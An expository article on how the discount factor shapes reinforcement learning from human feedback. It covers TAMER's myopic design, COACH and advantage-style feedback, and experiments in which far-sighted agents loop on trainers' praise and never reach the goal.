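# Discounting and Myopia in the Move from Trainer Reward to Comparison-Based Reward Learning

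## Reward, value and discount factors in training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to act in ways that earn a high numerical score. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the score. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that rule, but almost anyone could watch the program and tell whether it is doing well, so since the 2000s researchers have also used human judgements as the score. In both cases the program earns its score over time, and the discount factor is the number that sets how much a point earned later counts relative to a point earned now. Researchers have set it very differently at different times, and when the score comes from people, the choice can determine whether the program does its task at all.

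### States, rewards and returns

The agent is the program that acts. At each step it is in some state, such as a robot's square on a grid, and picks an action. A policy is a rule for picking an action in every state. Each action brings a reward, a positive or negative number that depends on the state and the action.

What the agent learns to maximize is normally the return, which adds the current reward to all the later ones and shrinks each of them once for every step of delay:

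G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that the designer chooses. A reward k steps away has weight γᵏ, so a high γ means that future rewards lose little weight. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) therefore uses "low discounting" to mean a γ near 1. Such wording in the older papers can be misleading, so it is safer to give γ itself.

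One reason to discount rewards is that their undiscounted sum can grow without limit if the task never ends, while any γ below 1 keeps the sum finite as long as the rewards are bounded. Discounting also favours reaching rewards sooner. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an agent that earns a single reward of 1 at the end of its route. With γ = 0.99, the reward is worth 0.86 if the route takes 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17.

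The same survey interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. The agent can then expect about 1/(1 − γ) steps in total. This is the effective horizon, the distance over which future reward still matters. It is 100 steps for γ = 0.99, 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and a single step for γ = 0. The horizon is a rough guide, since at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps over a third of its value. Its length in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. A hundred steps last 80 seconds if the agent acts every 800 milliseconds, but half a second if it acts every 5 milliseconds.

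Tasks also differ in whether the sum of rewards ever ends. An episodic task has states that end the episode, such as the exit of a maze, and reward that comes after the agent enters one does not count toward its earlier actions. A continuing task has no such states, so only γ limits how much later reward counts toward earlier actions. This difference matters a great deal when people supply the reward.

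### A small choice at three discount factors

Suppose an agent can choose between Take, which gives a single reward of 1 now, and Wait, which gives a single reward of 10 after five steps. With discount factor γ, the return is 1 for Take and 10γ⁵ for Wait.

| γ | Effective horizon | Return from Take | Return from Wait | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 1 | 0 | Take |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 1 | 0.31 | Take |
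| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1 | 9.51 | Wait |

The two actions have equal value when γ is about 0.63, which gives an effective horizon of under three steps. The prize is five steps away, so a large enough prize can affect the choice of action even from well beyond the effective horizon.

The returns in the table are action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy:

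Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

The E stands for an average over any randomness. The value of the state, V(s), is the expected return if the policy chooses the current action as well as the later ones. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage, which *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes as whether the chosen action does better or worse than expected. For a policy that chooses Take or Wait with equal probability at γ = 0.99, the state is worth about 5.26, so Wait has an advantage of about +4.26 and Take one of about −4.26. The optimal advantage compares each action with the best policy instead, which gives Wait 0 and Take about −8.51. In any state, the best action has an optimal advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one.

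When γ = 0, every term after the first in the formula for Q vanishes, so the action-value function equals the reward function, Q(s, a) = R(s, a). An agent with this setting is usually called "myopic", and myopic optimization is training that credits an action only with its own immediate reward.

Knox and Stone explain that setting γ = 0 removes the difficult part of reinforcement learning, working out which earlier action deserves credit for a later reward. The problem becomes supervised learning, fitting a function to labelled examples, for which researchers have older and better tools. But the trainer has to micromanage, because a myopic reward function can encode which action to take in each state but not what the task is for. At γ = 1, they note, a trainer could in principle just mark the goal, with a reward of 0 for the step that reaches it and −1 for any other step, and leave the agent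 to find the route. Such an agent might find a better route than the trainer knew, or a new one if somebody blocks the old one.

### Foresight from the optimizer and foresight from the judge

In the table, an agent learns to Wait only if γ is high enough to give the later reward of 10 sufficient weight. This foresight comes from the optimizer, the learning algorithm that sums later rewards and credits them to the action that led to them.

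A trainer who knows about the 10 can approve as soon as the agent chooses Wait, without adding up any rewards. If the trainer gives Wait +1 and Take −1, an agent with γ = 0 will choose Wait, even though it considers only the present step. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) based TAMER, an early system for learning from a live trainer, on the observation that a trainer can weigh an action's long-term effects and still respond within moments of seeing it. The signal is then a direct label on the behaviour, so the agent does not need to maximize a sum of future signals. In the vocabulary above, the trainer is giving something like an action value or an advantage, even if it is called reward.

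An optimizer with a long horizon can pick up any consequence that happens and affects the reward, including those no person would have predicted, while a judge's foresight is limited to what the judge can anticipate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) see that limit as an advantage in *MONA*, a proposal for safer training, and they treat the mix of the optimizer's and the judge's foresight as something a designer can adjust.

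### Counting the future twice

If both sources are good, having both might seem better still. It often isn't.

Suppose a corridor has a goal at one end, and entering the goal ends the episode. The trainer gives +1 for each step toward the goal and −0.5 for each step away. An agent with γ = 0 compares +1 with −0.5 in every square and walks straight to the goal.

With the same scores, an agent that maximizes return with γ = 0.99 never enters the goal. From the last square before it, entering gives a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards. Stepping back gives −0.5, but the agent can then step forward for another +1 and repeat the two moves forever, for a return of about 24.6. Pacing has a higher return than finishing once γ exceeds roughly 0.82, an effective horizon of less than six steps. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit because each pass gains more reward than it loses.

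The trainer correctly judged which steps were good. The +1 already meant "this gets you closer to the goal", but the optimizer treated it as reward to accumulate repeatedly.

The outcome depends on the level of the scores, which a myopic agent never uses. Subtracting 1 from both makes a step forward score 0 and a step back −1.5. The agent with γ = 0 behaves as before, because it still ranks the two actions in the same order. The agent with γ = 0.99 now loses by pacing, so it enters the goal. Subtracting 1 again gives −1 and −2.5, which creates a new problem. Every step now lowers the total, so this agent does best to end the episode in whichever way loses least. If it starts ten steps from the goal with a pit just behind it that also ends the episode, it will choose the pit, because falling in scores −2.5 and walking to the goal scores a discounted total of about −9.6.

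The level of the rewards can change the agent's decisions because the episode ends. In a continuing task with γ below 1, adding a constant c to every reward adds the same c/(1 − γ) to every return and changes no decision. Even the original scores would work if reaching the goal put the agent back at the start of the corridor, because walking forward forever would then have a return of 100, compared with 24.6 for pacing.

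*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that double counting is harmless when the best action in every state scores exactly 0. No sequence of actions can then total more than 0, and always taking the best action achieves 0, so the best possible return from every state is 0. The later terms in the formula for Q therefore add nothing, so Q equals the score itself and γ has no effect. The optimal advantage has this property by definition. If a judge reported it exactly, an optimizer could use the scores with any horizon and would only waste effort rediscovering what they already contained. The scores of 0 and −1.5 in the corridor work for this reason. But a function fitted to real judgements only approximates the optimal advantage, and if its best scores differ from 0, the bias for or against ending the episode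 can reappear.

### Not counting it at all

The opposite failure occurs when γ = 0 and the reward reflects only what happens immediately. The agent in the first example then takes the 1 and gives up the 10. A myopic agent also fails with the goal-marking reward of 0 and −1. Every action except the last scores −1, so the agent has no reason to prefer one direction over another until it is next to the goal.

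Farquhar and colleagues produced a version of this in a small grid world where the agent had to push a box into a hole. They gave the agent forward-looking approval and added random noise to it. The noisier the approval, the longer the optimizer's horizon had to be for the agent to perform well, and agents with both very noisy approval and a short horizon failed the task. This toy result suggests that foresight in the approval can partly replace foresight in the optimizer, so a designer who shortens the horizon has to supply more of the foresight through approval.

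### What a human signal contains

Human feedback is hard to interpret because people don't say which kind of judgement they are giving. In their grid-world studies, Knox and Stone asked participants to use "reward and punishment" to teach a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible, and left the strategy to them. Using the same key, one participant might reward every move he would have made himself, which is a forward-looking judgement, while another might reward only the arrival, which is closer to how reward works in ordinary reinforcement learning.

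Designers still have to choose how to interpret human feedback. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that existing methods convert it into a reward, a value or a decision rule. Of these, only conversion into a reward leads naturally to summing the feedback over time. Knox and Stone argue that designers should choose a discount factor to suit the signals people naturally give, rather than assume that people will adapt their signals to it. They grant that trainers adapt somewhat to the agent and that instructions can help.

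The form of the feedback adds a further complication. With a signal for each action, a person watches the agent live and presses a key for good or bad, and the system assigns the signal to what the agent did a moment earlier. With comparisons, a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The system then fits a reward model, a function that predicts reward for a state and action, so that the preferred clips tend to have higher total predicted reward. Comparing two clips of equal length gives no information about the overall level of reward because, as Knox and colleagues point out, adding the same constant to every predicted reward leaves the fit unchanged. A far-sighted agent in an episodic task depends on that level, as the corridor example shows.

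Earlier systems that learned from a live trainer's signals discounted future reward heavily, and TAMER discounted it completely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) fitted a reward model to human comparisons of clips and optimized it over the long horizons common in reinforcement learning. If a person comparing clips judges only what happens inside them, a long horizon is the right choice, because the optimizer has to account for later consequences that the judgement leaves out. If the person already allows for where each clip is heading, the 2017 method could count those consequences twice, as had happened when far-sighted agents learned from live trainers. Was the longer horizon chosen because of how people judge clips, or did it simply come with the algorithms used?

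## How early trainer-reward systems ignored the future

The long horizon of the 2017 method replaced an older practice of ignoring future reward. Knox and Stone (2008) introduced one system that followed this practice, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), and explained their reasons in print. The agent has no programmed reward, so the trainer's approval alone defines good behaviour.

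### How TAMER learns

The trainer watches the agent on a screen and has two keys, one worth +1 and the other −1. Several quick presses add up to a stronger signal. At every time step the agent runs through the same loop:

1. It adds up the key presses since the previous step to get a total, h.
2. If h is not 0, it compares h with what its reward model predicts for the recent behaviour and adjusts the model to shrink the error. If h is 0 it changes nothing, because the trainer may have looked away, or may be satisfied and have stopped.
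3. It observes the new state and predicts the trainer's reward for each available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

The second step is hard because people need at least 0.2 seconds to react, and a fast agent will have taken another action by then. In one of the two test tasks, a driving problem called Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that each press referred to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. Each recent time step then gets a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer meant it. If a press arrives just as a time step ends, that time step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

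TAMER accounts for only one delay, the trainer's reaction time. It assigns credit to actions far enough back to cover that delay, and does not trace a good outcome to a decision made a minute earlier.

This leaves supervised learning, and in both test tasks the agent fitted a linear function to the trainer's signals. The predictions only have to rank the actions correctly, not match the trainer's numbers. Knox and Stone also usually didn't need the random experimentation that most reinforcement learners rely on. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, the agent's prediction for it eventually drops below its prediction for some other action, and the agent tries that one instead.

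This is reinforcement learning at γ = 0, because an action's value is just its predicted reward, and the fourth step picks the action with the highest value. TAMER's Tetris player examined the board as it would look right after each possible placement of a piece, but only to describe the placement to the reward model. It did not estimate what reward later pieces might earn.

Knox and Stone ignored future reward on purpose. They wrote in 2009 that the trainer's signal already labels the behaviour, so feeding it to an ordinary reinforcement learner would be "unnecessary extra computation". At this stage they objected to a long horizon because it was redundant. They later showed that it could also do harm by making agents avoid the goal.

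### Discount factors in other systems

Several other groups had put human signals into more conventional reinforcement learning algorithms, which have a discount factor, γ. Isbell and colleagues trained Cobot, a software agent in an online text community. Thomaz and Breazeal had people teach an agent in a simulated kitchen. Suay and Chernova, León and colleagues, and Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues all worked with robots, the last group using spoken feedback. Pilarski and colleagues trained the controller of a prosthetic arm. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone collected the values of γ that these groups had used.

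| System | Type of task | γ | Effective horizon | Where Knox and Stone got the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER (2009) | Episodic | 0 | 1 step | Their own work |
| Isbell and colleagues (2006) | Continuing | 0.7 | 3.3 steps | Correspondence |
| Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) | Episodic | 0.75 | 4 steps | Publication |
| Suay and Chernova (2011) | Continuing | 0.75 | 4 steps | Publication |
| Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) | Episodic | 0.9 | 10 steps | Correspondence |
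| León and colleagues (2011) | Continuing | 0.9 | 10 steps | Correspondence |
| Pilarski and colleagues (2011) | Continuing | 0.99 | 100 steps | Publication |

Knox and Stone note that γ is rarely below 0.9 when a programmer writes the reward. Four of the seven values are clearly below 0.9, and two are at 0.9.

The prosthetic arm's controller was also short-sighted, even though its γ of 0.99 is an ordinary value, because it acted every 5 milliseconds. At 200 steps a second, a reward one second away counted for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of an immediate one. An agent that acts every 800 milliseconds would need a γ of about 0.2 to discount as steeply in clock time. To discount future rewards at the same rate as that slower agent does with γ = 0.9, the arm's controller would have needed a γ of about 0.9993.

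By the same arithmetic, a γ of 0.9 elsewhere in the table could mean a horizon of less than a second or of several minutes. Knox and Stone convert only the arm's entry into seconds. The table is good evidence that these groups used lower discount factors than was usual, but weaker evidence of how far ahead their agents looked in real time.

The trend toward low discount factors (γ) is weak evidence that anyone other than Knox and Stone had thought about discounting. Three of the values came from emails with two researchers, Isbell and Morales, because the publications had not reported them. Knox and Stone write that the trend had "gone unnoticed until now". Some of these groups may have chosen γ carefully and left it out of their papers, or tried higher values and seen them fail. But if they had thought human feedback required a low γ, they would probably have said so. Most likely, TAMER's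 myopia was a considered choice, and the other groups used a low γ because it worked. The general justification came in 2012, after all of these systems had been built.

Some designs had no discount factor to choose. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe one called Advise, which counts each signal as a vote that an action was right or wrong. If the trainer votes correctly with probability C, and "right" votes for an action outnumber "wrong" ones by Δ, the agent gives the action a probability of

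C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

of being correct. With C = 0.8 and three more votes for than against, that is 98%. Here the signals are evidence about which action is best, so there is no reward to add up over time.

### Whether trainers look ahead

Myopia is safe only if trainers look ahead, and Knox and Stone assumed in 2009 that they do. Their Mountain Car results give this assumption some indirect support. In that task, a simulated car starts between two steep hills and must rock back and forth to gather enough momentum to reach the top of one, so driving away from the goal is often the right move. An agent with γ = 0 doesn't take the later climb into account when it chooses whether to back up, so it can learn to do so only if the trainer's signals favour it.

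Nineteen people each trained three TAMER agents for 20 episodes, and Knox and Stone counted only the second and third agents. They compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa, a reinforcement learning algorithm that received the programmed reward. One version was tuned for the best total reward over 3 episodes and the other for the best total over 20. On average, the TAMER agents did better than the first version throughout. They also did better than the second for the first five episodes and roughly matched it afterwards. Even the five worst trainers produced agents that did only somewhat worse than the second version. The foresight in the agents' behaviour must have come from their trainers.

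However, these trainers were working with an agent that responded only to immediate signals. Knox and Stone strongly suspect that trainers adjust to the algorithm they are training, and a person who sees that only immediate approval has any effect may learn to give it. The result shows that people can consider future consequences on behalf of a myopic agent, but it is less certain that they would do so unprompted.

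Trainers can also use reward to prompt a future action, rather than to judge where a past one will lead. In a user study reported in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006), people sometimes rewarded the agent for something it had not done yet, to steer it toward the next action. A system that treats every signal as a judgment of a past action, as TAMER does, would wrongly credit such a reward to whatever the agent had just done. Thomaz and Breazeal changed their simulated robot so that it could take guidance as well as feedback, and a second user study found significant improvements on several measures of learning.

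Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers' standards rise as the agent improves, so that the same action earns less praise later. They had not tested this, but MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) did in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, with an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, they moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and +50 (reward). The researchers had scripted everything the dog did. In the first two episodes, each group saw a dog that was "bad" (walked straight through the green), "alright" (avoided the green by a detour) or "good" (took the shortest permitted route). In the third episode, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the scores people gave to the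 first step of that episode, which was the same step from the same square in all three groups.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score | Advantage of the step over earlier behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the other two (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. So people praised a step when it improved on what the dog had been doing and otherwise marked it down. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback depends on the agent's current policy, and that the advantage is a good model of that feedback.

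The experiment is also relevant to foresight, although the researchers did not design it to study that. The first step of the detour neither touches a green square nor reaches the yellow one, so anyone who gives that step a high or low score is judging it by where it leads.

The advantage does not match all of the scores, though. A dog that has always taken the detour and takes it again has done no better or worse than before, so its step has an advantage of zero, yet the participants who saw this dog gave the lowest scores of the three groups. Perhaps they were punishing it for failing to improve. A fixed standard matches the scores no better, because it would give the same score in every group. People seem to have mixed the two, giving some credit for improvement and some penalty for falling short of the best route. The January 2017 version of the paper does not give the number of participants,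 and the scores varied widely within each group (the standard deviations were between 20 and 25), so it would be unwise to rely on the exact values.

### COACH: feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this finding and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second learned function that estimates the value of each state. After every step the critic computes

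δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. This measures how much better or worse the step went than expected. If the critic's estimates are accurate, δ equals the advantage of the action on average. COACH removes the critic and puts the trainer's feedback, f, where δ would have gone:

Δθ = α · f · ∇log π(a | s)

Here θ is the set of numbers that define the policy, α sets the size of the change, and the last factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more common, and negative feedback makes it less common.

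Suppose three actions in some state have values of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent always picks the first. The middle action then has an advantage of +5 over the agent's current choice. Once the agent adopts the middle action, its advantage is 0, so the trainer can stop pressing keys. If the agent moves on to the best action, the middle one has an advantage of −5. Animal trainers use feedback like this, rewarding a rough attempt early on and refusing to reward it later, and MacGlashan and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could learn from it. TAMER has trouble with such feedback because it treats each signal as a sample of a fixed quantity.

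The COACH update no longer includes a critic or a discount factor. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage for some γ, COACH converges to a policy that is locally optimal for reward discounted at that γ. The trainer's horizon then determines how far-sighted the agent's behaviour is, even though the algorithm never adds up future reward. To give such feedback exactly, a person would need to know the agent's policy, but in practice people have to estimate it by watching the agent.

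Feedback that represents an action's advantage also avoids the double counting that ruins far-sighted learning from trainer reward. In any state, the actions' advantages average to 0 when weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The expected feedback on every later step is therefore 0, whatever the agent does now, so adding it to the current action's feedback doesn't change the expected total. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this property to prove that a version of COACH still converges when it credits earlier actions with later feedback.

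MacGlashan and colleagues gave the robot version of COACH an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions, because people press keys much less often than the robot acts. A signal that arrives k steps after an action applies to that action with weight λᵏ. This is arithmetically the same as discounting future feedback with γ = λ, so the robot version is not strictly myopic. For signals of +1 and −1, they set λ to 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of about two-thirds of a second at 33 milliseconds per step. For a special signal of +4, they set it to 0.9999, which extends the horizon to about five and a half minutes. The trainer could therefore choose with each key press whether to reward a moment or a whole sequence.

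A separate setting shifts all feedback earlier by the trainer's reaction time, which was six steps, or 0.2 seconds, on the robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which describes a later neural-network version, reports that one step of just over a second suited its task and trainers.

With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours from its camera image, each in under two minutes, including following a ball and going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. TAMER also tended to forget. In one test, the trainer had used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay put near the ball, and had also taught it to move forward near the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove off. If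 TAMER predicts a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for moving, a single +1 pulls the prediction for staying down toward 1, so the praise discourages the behaviour, whereas in COACH any positive signal strengthens it.

The only trainer in this demonstration was one of the paper's authors, who knew which teaching strategies COACH could use, so the result gives little idea of how an ordinary user would fare. It does show that two algorithms can both rely on the trainer to consider future consequences yet interpret the same key press differently. Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests with simulated feedback, the convergence of such algorithms depended critically on whether the feedback was the kind they assumed.

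### What myopia bought and what it cost

The advantage of this approach was speed. Knox and Stone's instructions gave their Tetris trainers about ten minutes to practice and fifteen for the experiment. By the third game, the nine trainers' agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game. The closest of the published methods they compared cleared 5 lines at that point and took 120 games to reach 50. At least a quarter of the trainers in each of the two test tasks could not program.

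The TAMER agent then stopped improving. Most trainers gave no more feedback after the fifth game, saying they did not think they could make the agent play any better. Policy-search methods, which used the game's own score, eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games and had learned nothing in the first hundred. Myopia is only one possible reason for the gap, since TAMER also used a simple linear model and had only minutes of feedback to learn from. But a myopic agent stops improving when its trainer has no more advice to give, while an agent that maximizes a score can keep practising alone.

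A trainer-reward agent is limited by how well its trainer can recognize good moves, rather than how well the trainer can make them. Zhang and colleagues describe Deep TAMER, a later neural-network version of TAMER, whose agent outperformed the people who had trained it because recognizing a good move is easier than making one. But if people consistently punish a move that would lead to a better result later, an agent with γ = 0 has no way to discover their mistake.

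The trainer also has to micromanage the agent, because the signals cannot convey the goal itself. Clever teaching can reduce this work. To get the robot to drive to the cylinder, the COACH trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it there, and finally gave the +4 reward for the whole trip. But the trainer had to plan these steps, and the robot still learned a set of responses to what its camera showed.

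Knox and Stone left for future work the harder case where the trainer cannot judge behaviour soon after it happens, because part of it is hidden or its results arrive late. If a trainer waits for the result and then presses a key to praise a decision made long before, TAMER will assign that praise to whatever the agent was doing about half a second before the key press.

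## Why long horizons failed with trainer reward

The usual way to have an agent itself credit early decisions for late results is to raise the discount factor γ. Knox and Stone tried this with trainers' reward signals in 2012. Agents with a high γ often learned to avoid the goal their trainers wanted them to reach. They attributed this to the trainers' praise.

### More praise than punishment

Thomaz and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative messages. On average, 69.8% of the messages were positive. Knox and Stone report that 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative messages even in the first quarter of each session, when the robot was still making most of its mistakes. Thomaz and Breazeal had looked at that quarter because they first assumed that people were praising the robot more as it improved.

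Thomaz and Breazeal suggest two reasons. People may have treated the robot as a pupil who needed encouragement, and several said they thought it would learn better from praise. Or they may have stopped punishing the robot because it didn't visibly react.

Knox and Stone found an even stronger tendency in their own records of 27 people who had taught TAMER agents to play Tetris and 19 who had taught them Mountain Car. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear even ten lines a game, yet their trainers still gave more positive reward than negative.

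These agents were all short-sighted, so the trainers' general generosity with reward did them little harm. In an episodic task, however, that generosity makes continuing more attractive to a far-sighted agent than finishing.

### How praise keeps an agent from its goal

The agent that paced back and forth in the corridor had found a positive circuit, a loop of behavior with net positive reward. Most navigation tasks allow loops, and if the trainer gives more praise than punishment, at least one loop will probably be a positive circuit.

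Suppose a loop of four steps earns +1, +1, +1 and −1, an average of 0.5 a step. At γ = 0.99, going round it forever is worth about 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. (Knox and Stone's 2012 paper misprints this total as 100, which their later article corrects.) Suppose also that the agent could take ten steps toward the goal, earning 0.5 for each, and then enter the goal for a reward of 5. That route is worth

0.5 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰)/(1 − 0.99) + 0.99¹⁰ × 5 ≈ 4.8 + 4.5 = 9.3

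so the agent loops. The trainer made the last step worth ten times as much as an ordinary one, but it would have to be worth more than a hundred times as much, because it has to outweigh everything the loop would go on paying. At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth only 5 and the two choices tie. At γ = 1 its total is infinite, and no finite reward for reaching the goal can compete.

Programmers who write reward functions had run into such loops by the late 1990s, but they could rewrite the function. A trainer would have to make sure that no loop gave a positive total reward, while reacting to the agent in real time. Knox and Stone thought this might be "severely unnatural" for people, and predicted that agents would do better with a low γ on episodic, goal-based tasks.

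### The same rewards at fifteen discount factors

Knox and Stone first tested the prediction on old data. They fitted a reward model to the recorded signals of each of the 19 Mountain Car trainers. They then froze the 19 models and used each one as the reward function for a reinforcement learning algorithm, at 15 values of γ from 0 to 1. Every agent practised for 4,000 episodes. An episode ended when the car reached the top of the hill or after 400 steps.

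At γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible score over the last 500 episodes, meaning the car never reached the top in time. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents had still learned to collect reward, since with every model the agent earned more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and each was looping through roughly the same states. These agents had usually driven well early in training, but their performance collapsed as they learned more.

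Because the reward functions were frozen, only the discount factor could have caused the change. But the trainers had been teaching agents with γ = 0 and may have adapted to them. A trainer who saw a car circling might have started to punish it. The analysis therefore shows that it is unsafe to reuse rewards meant for a myopic agent in a far-sighted one. It leaves open whether people could teach a far-sighted agent directly.

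### Training far-sighted agents live

Knox and Stone's second study in 2012 gave people that chance. Trainers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each trainer's robot used one of five discount factors (γ) throughout training, so trainers could see its effects and respond to them.

The robot ran an algorithm that Knox and Stone later named VI-TAMER. It fits a reward model to the trainer's key presses as TAMER does, but chooses actions by value iteration, a standard method for working out the long-term value of every state. For each square s, it repeatedly applies the update

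V(s) ← max over a of [R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

where R is the reward model's current prediction and s′ is the square that action a leads to. The robot has a map of the maze, so it knows s′ in advance. It updates all 30 squares about 40 times during each 800-millisecond step, and so adapts to new signals from the trainer within a few steps. This near-perfect planning matters for the experiment, because if the robot does badly, the fault must lie in what it is trying to maximize.

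Training stopped once the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 for each γ. Success fell steadily as γ rose. Robots with γ = 0 were significantly more likely to reach the water all five times than those with γ = 0.9 (p = 0.0325) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), but the difference from γ = 0.7 was not significant.

Within each group, the robots that never reached the water had received the highest ratios of positive to negative reward. The ratio that separated failure from success also fell as γ rose, so trainers of far-sighted robots had to give a larger share of negative reward to succeed. Some trainers discovered this, and most of those with γ at 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative reward, while all those in the γ = 0 group gave mostly positive reward. A trainer in the γ = 0.9 group wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward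 key and that only punishment worked.

Knox and Stone then searched each trainer's final reward model for positive loops, meaning loops whose total reward is positive, and found at least one in 35 of the 42 models (83.3%). Their later papers report this result as 86.6% and 66.7%, but the second figure was originally the share of trainers who gave mostly positive reward, and the count of 35 is the most reliable. That count includes models from trainers whose robots had a low γ and so never exploited the loops. The seven trainers whose models had no positive loops had all given much more punishment than praise, with positive-to-negative ratios below 0.63. Half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward still created at least one positive loop.

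Trainers adapted, but usually not enough. The groups were small, and more practice might have helped, since each person trained for about four minutes at most. But the people who succeeded with a far-sighted robot tended to do so by punishing it most of the time, which is an odd requirement for a system meant to let ordinary people teach naturally.

### Why people create these loops

Psychologists later found positive circuits in experiments without a learning robot. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house without entering the garden. The participants saw single moves in random order, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. The researchers added up each person's responses to six moves that form a loop, with four correct steps along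 or back onto the path and two wrong ones through the garden. For 36 of the 39 people, the total was positive.

Most of these people thought that dogs take future rewards into account. When the researchers asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises or nothing at all, 92% said it would prefer the scoldings and praises. Their answers imply that a reward-seeking dog would want to take the loop, since their feedback gave it more praise than scolding.

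Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to tell the learner which actions are correct, and expect it to treat them as information rather than something to collect. The problem can therefore arise even when the trainer isn't generous. A trainer who gives +1 for every right step and −1 for every wrong one still makes the six-step loop worth +2. About half of the participants followed a pattern close to this one. A second group of the same size rewarded any move that stayed on the path, including moves away from the house, so a dog could have collected reward by pacing up and down. Only one person's feedback would have suited a learner that maximizes reward.

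In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. On the last day it walked the loop, and 24 of them still gave it a positive total reward. They had reduced their rewards for correct steps as the dog improved, perhaps to wean it off them, but not to zero. The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour, so nobody saw it exploit the loop repeatedly, which would have given them a reason to stop it. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) added experiments in which people taught learning algorithms that responded to their feedback. Some of the algorithms treated the feedback as reward, and others treated it as information. Across all the experiments, people remained strongly biased toward using feedback as information.

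### Removing the end of the episode

If trainers keep creating loops, designers can try to make the loops harmless. They could convert all human feedback to negative numbers, so that the agent always has an incentive to finish. Knox and Stone rejected this because it treats every way an episode can end as a success and prevents the trainer from marking one as a failure. They also considered rewarding the agent for finishing, much as a person who finishes one job can then earn from another.

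*Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) tested a version of this second idea. When the robot reached the water, the experiment returned it to the start of the maze, where it kept earning reward that it could credit to actions from before it reached the water. This made the task a continuing one for the robot. The 2017 comparison method also hid the ends of episodes from its agents.

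In the earlier example, the route to the goal takes 11 steps and is worth 9.3. If the agent repeats this route forever, starting again each time it reaches the goal, the return becomes 9.3/(1 − 0.99¹¹), or about 89. The loop is still worth 50, so the agent now goes to the goal. Extra praise on every step can no longer change this decision. The agent can still prefer a loop if the trainer gives it more reward per step than the route to the goal.

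Knox and Stone repeated the maze study with this change and kept data from 107 trainers. Success rates were now similar for every γ below 1 and highest at γ = 0.99, where 19 of 23 trainers got the robot to the water five times. At γ = 1, which is unsuitable for a task that never ends, 12 of 23 did. Positive reward was also no longer associated with failure. In the groups with γ at 0.9 or below, the more successful robots had received a higher proportion of it, as one would expect.

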